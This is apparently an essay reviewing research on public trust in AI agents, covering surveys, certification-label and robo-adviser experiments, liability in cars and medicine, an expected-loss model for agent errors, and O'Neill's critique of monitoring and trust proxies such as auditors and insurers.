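A shopper may tell a researcher that she distrusts AI agents and still let one spend her money every week. Whether she is wise to use it depends on how often it makes mistakes. Research on trust therefore has to measure separately what people say, what they do, and how well their reliance matches the system's reliability. An assurance may affect one of these and not the others. For example, Israelsen notes that an assurance can change how much a person trusts an agent but can't force them to act on that trust.

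*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They thought AI was bad at maths, but used it at two in the morning when they had nobody else to ask. People may similarly keep using a convenient agent whatever they think of its logs.

### What people tell surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Respondents said how far they agreed with statements that began "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if".

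| Condition | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors its accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train their staff to use it responsibly | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
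| An independent third party vouches for it | 74% |

The average was 83%, with countries ranging from 69% in Japan to 89% in Türkiye and Nigeria. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the average rose from 72% to 80%.

These shares include people who only "somewhat" agreed, and nobody had to choose between clear accountability and, say, a more accurate system. Seven of the eight answers lie within four points of one another, which suggests that most people were approving of safeguards in general. The statement about accountability could refer to a named employee, a regulator or a company that has promised to pay, and none of the eight statements mentions a log. KPMG, which helped to fund the study, sells AI assurance services, although the university team did the research independently.

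Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of the attitudes associated with trust in AI. The strongest predictor combined a belief that existing laws make AI safe with confidence in the organisations that use it. Its weight in the model was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. But 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so their belief that rules and remedies will protect them (structural assurance) can't have depended much on knowing the rules. It is also unclear from the model which attitude came first, since people who already like AI may assume that somebody regulates it properly.

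More than half of respondents were wary of trusting AI, but two thirds said they used it regularly. Two thirds of employees also admitted to relying on its output at work without evaluating it.

### Experiments with labels

Several experiments have used certification labels to test whether an assurance changes people's minds. The labels indicate that somebody has checked a system but don't include the evidence.

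*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route, and rated their trust in AI for each from 0 to 100. They then saw a label that auditors award to digital services for meeting 35 criteria, and rated both uses again as if the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Even with the label, people trusted high-stakes AI less than they had trusted low-stakes AI without it.

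Everyone in that study saw the label between the two ratings, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected a higher second rating. de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem in their first experiment by showing the label to one group and not to another. Across three experiments, labels still increased trust and people's stated intention to use the AI, and a label that listed its principles worked better than a plain one. The first experiment had only 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages.

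De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. That is reasonable if the unlabelled system failed an audit, but a small developer may be unable to afford one. Its agent would then lose users without being any less reliable.

Other experiments found that seals had no general effect on trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals made no difference unless people trusted the institution that issued them. In another experiment, with 203 participants in Germany, who certified the system mattered most, and a company's certification of its own system had a negligible effect. A company that merely announces it keeps good logs may therefore persuade few people.

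In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured a decision as well as an attitude. In an online experiment, they asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser to invest. The first group had an automated adviser with no assurance, the second had one certified by TÜV (a German inspection body known for checking cars), and the third had one that had been mathematically proved to work correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

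| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Automated, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Automated, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 |

Trust and investment did not differ significantly among the automated advisers. The mathematical proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. This is slightly worrying, since few of them could have followed such a proof. The adviser's results mattered more than any assurance. People who learned it had lost 3% a year trusted it far less than those who learned it had gained 10%.

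The null result on investment does not rule out a useful effect. The verified adviser received €4,346 more on average than the one with no assurance. Estimated from the spread of investments in the whole sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about €3,200 less to €11,900 more. The money was also imaginary, and the researchers told participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a caveat that a company might leave out of its marketing.

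### What happens once people use the system

A label probably matters most before people have used a system themselves. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) notes that two people can judge the same system differently because one relies on a label and the other on first-hand use. In one experiment, 644 people used an AI tool to identify bacterial infestation. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, certification raised initial trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After people had used the tool, its reliability was the main influence on trust and vigilance, and certification no longer had a direct effect.

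Certification also reduced trust indirectly when a tool performed badly. People were more disappointed by a certified tool than by an uncertified one, and that disappointment lowered their trust in it. A company that advertises its audit trail may lose trust in the same way after its agent's first serious mistake.

The experiment also bears on calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable a system is. When the tool was unreliable, certification helped people follow its correct advice more often. Calibrated trust also requires people to reject wrong advice, which lower vigilance could make harder.

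Users of an agent may also get less experience to learn from. Someone who identifies bacteria with a tool can learn the right answer within minutes, but a person whose agent has bought a slightly worse insurance policy may not find out for years. Until then, they may have only the label to judge the agent by.

### Who pays for a crash or a misdiagnosis

Research on cars and medicine comes closer to testing the effect of liability itself. The Shop's *Consumers Concerned by Driver Liability in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports a consumer survey in which 35% of people said they would not buy a car with self-driving features if the driver were liable for crashes, while 20% said this would make no difference. Of the respondents overall, 49% expected to feel more stressed when using the features and 13% expected to feel less stressed. Asked about cars that already have such features, 41% said they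 would rarely or never use them if the driver were liable.

These answers are reasonable even if people know nothing about how safe the cars are, because making the driver liable increases what a crash could cost the driver without changing the crash rate. However, the survey asked about making the user liable, and a maker's promise to accept liability might attract fewer people than the threat of liability deters. The answers are also predictions, and drivers who say they would switch off a convenient feature may keep using it, like the students who distrusted AI but used it anyway.

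In medicine, liability can change what professionals do without changing what they believe. American experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits could encourage doctors to follow AI advice, contrary to the common assumption that Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) note in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* describes one experiment in which a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged doctors' decisions. Participants were less inclined to hold a doctor liable when the doctor gave standard care, and also when the doctor accepted the AI's recommendation.

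If juries think this way, a doctor who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to follow the AI even when her own judgement is better. Office workers could have a similar reason to let an agent's bad decision stand, since they can blame the agent for it but would be named in the log if they overrode it. Good records of overrides could then make people rely more on an agent for a reason unrelated to its quality, unless the company also examines decisions that nobody overrode.

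### The missing experiment

None of these experiments let people read an agent's activity log or varied a company's written promise to compensate them. Researchers have also paid more attention to explaining AI than to accountability for it. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) sorted 329 papers by topic and assigned 53 to explainability, transparency and interpretability but only five to accountability. Its search ended before most of today's agents existed, so newer work may have begun to fill the gap. But conclusions about logs and liability statements still depend heavily on analogies with labels, cars and doctors.

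Researchers could adapt the design of *The Twofold Role of Legal Liability Misattribution* (2023), a survey in China about intentions to buy automated cars. Its 1,524 respondents read about a fatal crash and said who they thought should be liable. They then learned whom the authorities had held liable, which the researchers had varied at random. An experiment on shopping agents could similarly assign people at random to receive a readable log, a promise of compensation, both or neither. It would then need to record:

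- how much they say they trust the agent
- how many purchases in a hundred they think it gets wrong
- how much real money they let it spend
- how many planted mistakes they catch

The second measure is the most informative. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 2% of purchases. A promise of compensation gives people a good reason to let it spend more, but should have little effect on their estimate of its error rate unless they take the promise as a sign of quality. If their estimate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the promise has misled them, even if they are right to use the agent. A log of 100 past purchases that includes two mistakes should move a wrong estimate toward 2%. If it only makes people feel safer, they are responding to the fact that a log exists rather than to what it records.

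### What a promise changes for the user

The difference between a safer agent and a safer bargain is easy to see in figures. Suppose each of those mistaken purchases costs the user $500. Her expected loss per purchase, after any compensation, is

U = p × L × (1 − r)

where p is the error rate, L is the loss from each error, and r is the share of losses she recovers. If she normally recovers 10%, because she can't prove what happened and nobody has agreed to pay, U is 0.02 × 500 × 0.9, or $9. If a log and a promise of liability raise recovery to 80%, U falls to $2.

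If the agent saves her $5 worth of time on each purchase, she should do her own shopping when her expected loss is $9 and use the agent when it is $2. The lower expected loss makes her reliance reasonable, even though the agent still makes a mistake in one purchase out of 50.

The provider could have cut the user's average loss to the same $2 per purchase by keeping the old recovery rate and reducing errors to about 0.44%. The user might not notice the difference, but the improved agent would cause $2.22 of total damage per purchase, while the unimproved one still causes $10, of which the provider now pays $8.

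An average recovery of 80% can also hide large differences between users. Everyone might get back $400 of each $500 lost, or four people in five might get everything back and the fifth nothing. Those who get nothing are likely to be people who missed a deadline, didn't understand the log or gave up arguing.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the user and the provider. If one mistake in ten costs an outsider $1,000, say, because the agent sends someone's personal details to the wrong seller, that adds $2 per purchase, which the user has no reason to count. The formula also doesn't cover harm that money can't repair, such as when the agent orders the wrong medicine and the right one arrives too late.

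Compensation can even cause more purchases to go wrong. Suppose the user can check each basket before the agent pays, which takes $3 worth of her time and catches half the errors. If she recovers 10% of her losses, the check saves her an average of $4.50 per purchase, so she does it. If she recovers 80%, it saves her only $1, so she stops checking, and the share of purchases that go wrong rises from 1% to 2%. She is better off with the higher compensation, but the combined cost to her and the provider, including her time, rises from $8 to $10 per purchase.

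*Optimal Medical Liability for AI* analyses this problem in medicine, where a payment that gives an AI's developer a reason to take care may also insure patients who ignore their treatment. The paper shows that liability can give the developer the right incentive if the record separates the AI's errors from the patient's conduct and the natural course of the disease, but that the ideal outcome may be impossible if the record is too coarse to do so. A shopping agent's log could help by showing whether the user saw the basket and how long she had to check it. The provider might use the same entry as an excuse not to pay, so it would have to state in its promise, in advance, how much checking it expects from the user.

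### Reassurance without information

Assurances can comfort people without giving them much information. Tausch and colleagues cite research from 1999 on WebTrust, a seal for online shops. Accountants awarded it for sound business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. People could make the same mistake with "every action logged", which can be true even when the log is full of the agent's errors.

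Explaining the label doesn't always help. When Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their label, 11 had understood its security criterion roughly as its designers intended, but only two had understood "fair user interaction". Some interviewees warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and most of these assurances do leave out accuracy. A user would learn more from a statement such as "2% of purchases go wrong, and we refund 80% of the loss" than from a seal.

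Few users would read the log behind the seal. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and reported in 2014 that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. An agent's log is usually longer and harder to follow than a licence agreement. Knowles and colleagues similarly argue that explanations of AI can take unreasonable time and energy to understand, even for people who want to understand them.

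Bakos and his colleagues tested the theory that an "informed minority" of customers who study the terms and avoid bad ones may lead companies to improve them for everyone, without everyone having to read them. They concluded that the minority was too small to have that effect. The minority reading logs would probably be even smaller, since most logs are private, and it would have to consist of people whose job is to read them.

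### O'Neill's objection to monitoring

By 2002, Britain had imposed targets, inspections and record-keeping on its doctors, teachers and other public servants to restore public trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought these measures might be damaging trust instead, as she argued that year in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. The paperwork took time away from the work, the targets rewarded whatever was easy to measure, and constant checking treated conscientious people as suspects. Publishing more information did not help much either, because it gave the public more to sort through but no better way to judge it.

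Experiments with people give her view some support. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006 that many participants gave less to a partner who had forced them to give a minimum amount than to one who had left them free to choose. These participants took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

An agent has no professional pride for logging to hurt, so this part of the objection applies mainly to the people around it. More logging could change how they work and leave the company knowing less about its agent. A reviewer who knows that her employer records how long she spends on each message may leave each one open for 30 seconds, whether or not she has read it. An engineer may stop writing down doubts that could later appear in court.

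Monitoring can displace trust only where trust has some other basis. A patient may know from years of experience that her doctor is careful and kind, but a customer has no comparable history with an agent that a company installed last month and that may run on a different model next month. *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead* (Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman went further and denied that people have a relationship of trust with a computer at all. If a network fails, it can't compensate them, so they turn to the people or organisations that promised a working service.

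O'Neill wanted to keep accountability but make it more "intelligent". She wanted people with enough time, expertise and independence to judge the work and report on it in terms that others can use. She also argued that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy, which is close to what automation researchers mean by calibration. A campaign that increased trust in good and bad agents equally would not achieve that aim.

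O'Neill's own example of useful evidence resembles a promise of liability. In a 2013 talk, she described a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to trust it without seeing its stock records. A provider that refunds an agent's mistakes on request does something similar, and its promise can also be a sign of quality if the same promise would cost the maker of a worse agent more. But a refund makes up for nearly all the harm that bad socks can do, and it rarely does that for an agent with access to someone's email.

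### Trust by proxy

Most people rely on things they can't assess, such as lifts and medicines, because they believe someone competent has checked them. Scharowski and colleagues call such checkers "trust surrogates", because they let users trust an institution instead of the technology. For agents, trust surrogates could include auditors who inspect logs, insurers who pay claims, and journalists who investigate incidents. If someone else reads the logs, ordinary users don't have to read them themselves.

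This is a good reply to the complaint that users don't read logs, but users then have to trust the proxy. Cryptography doesn't remove the need for trust, because users of a tamper-evident log still have to trust the data that goes into it. The same is true of blockchains, and Blincoe and colleagues cite research that for this reason describes them as "confidence machines" rather than "trustless", the term enthusiasts use.

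The proxies also have different reasons to get the answer right. An insurer has money at stake, but only in the losses it covers. A journalist may expose harm that no policy covers, but usually arrives after something has gone wrong. An auditor can investigate earlier, but may be less thorough if they depend on the company for fees. Knowles and colleagues add that an auditor's criteria may not match the user's. For example, an auditor might test whether a log is complete when the user only wants to know whether the agent will buy the wrong thing.

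Several proxies are better than one only if they have separate evidence. If the auditor reads the company's log, the insurer relies on the auditor's report and the journalist quotes the insurer, all three depend on the log, and a company that left failed purchases out of it would deceive them all. The insurer's own claims records or the journalist's interviews with customers could reveal the omission, because the company doesn't control either source.

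Users also need to know whether a proxy such as an auditor ever rejects an agent. Suppose 80 of 100 agents on the market are reliable. If an auditor approves all 100, a user who picks an approved agent has an 80% chance of getting a reliable one, the same as if she had picked at random. If the auditor approves the 80 reliable agents and rejects 15 of the other 20, her chance rises to 80 out of 85, or about 94%. She can learn more from an auditor's list of rejected agents than from a seal of approval, but a company that has failed an audit has a strong reason to keep the result private.
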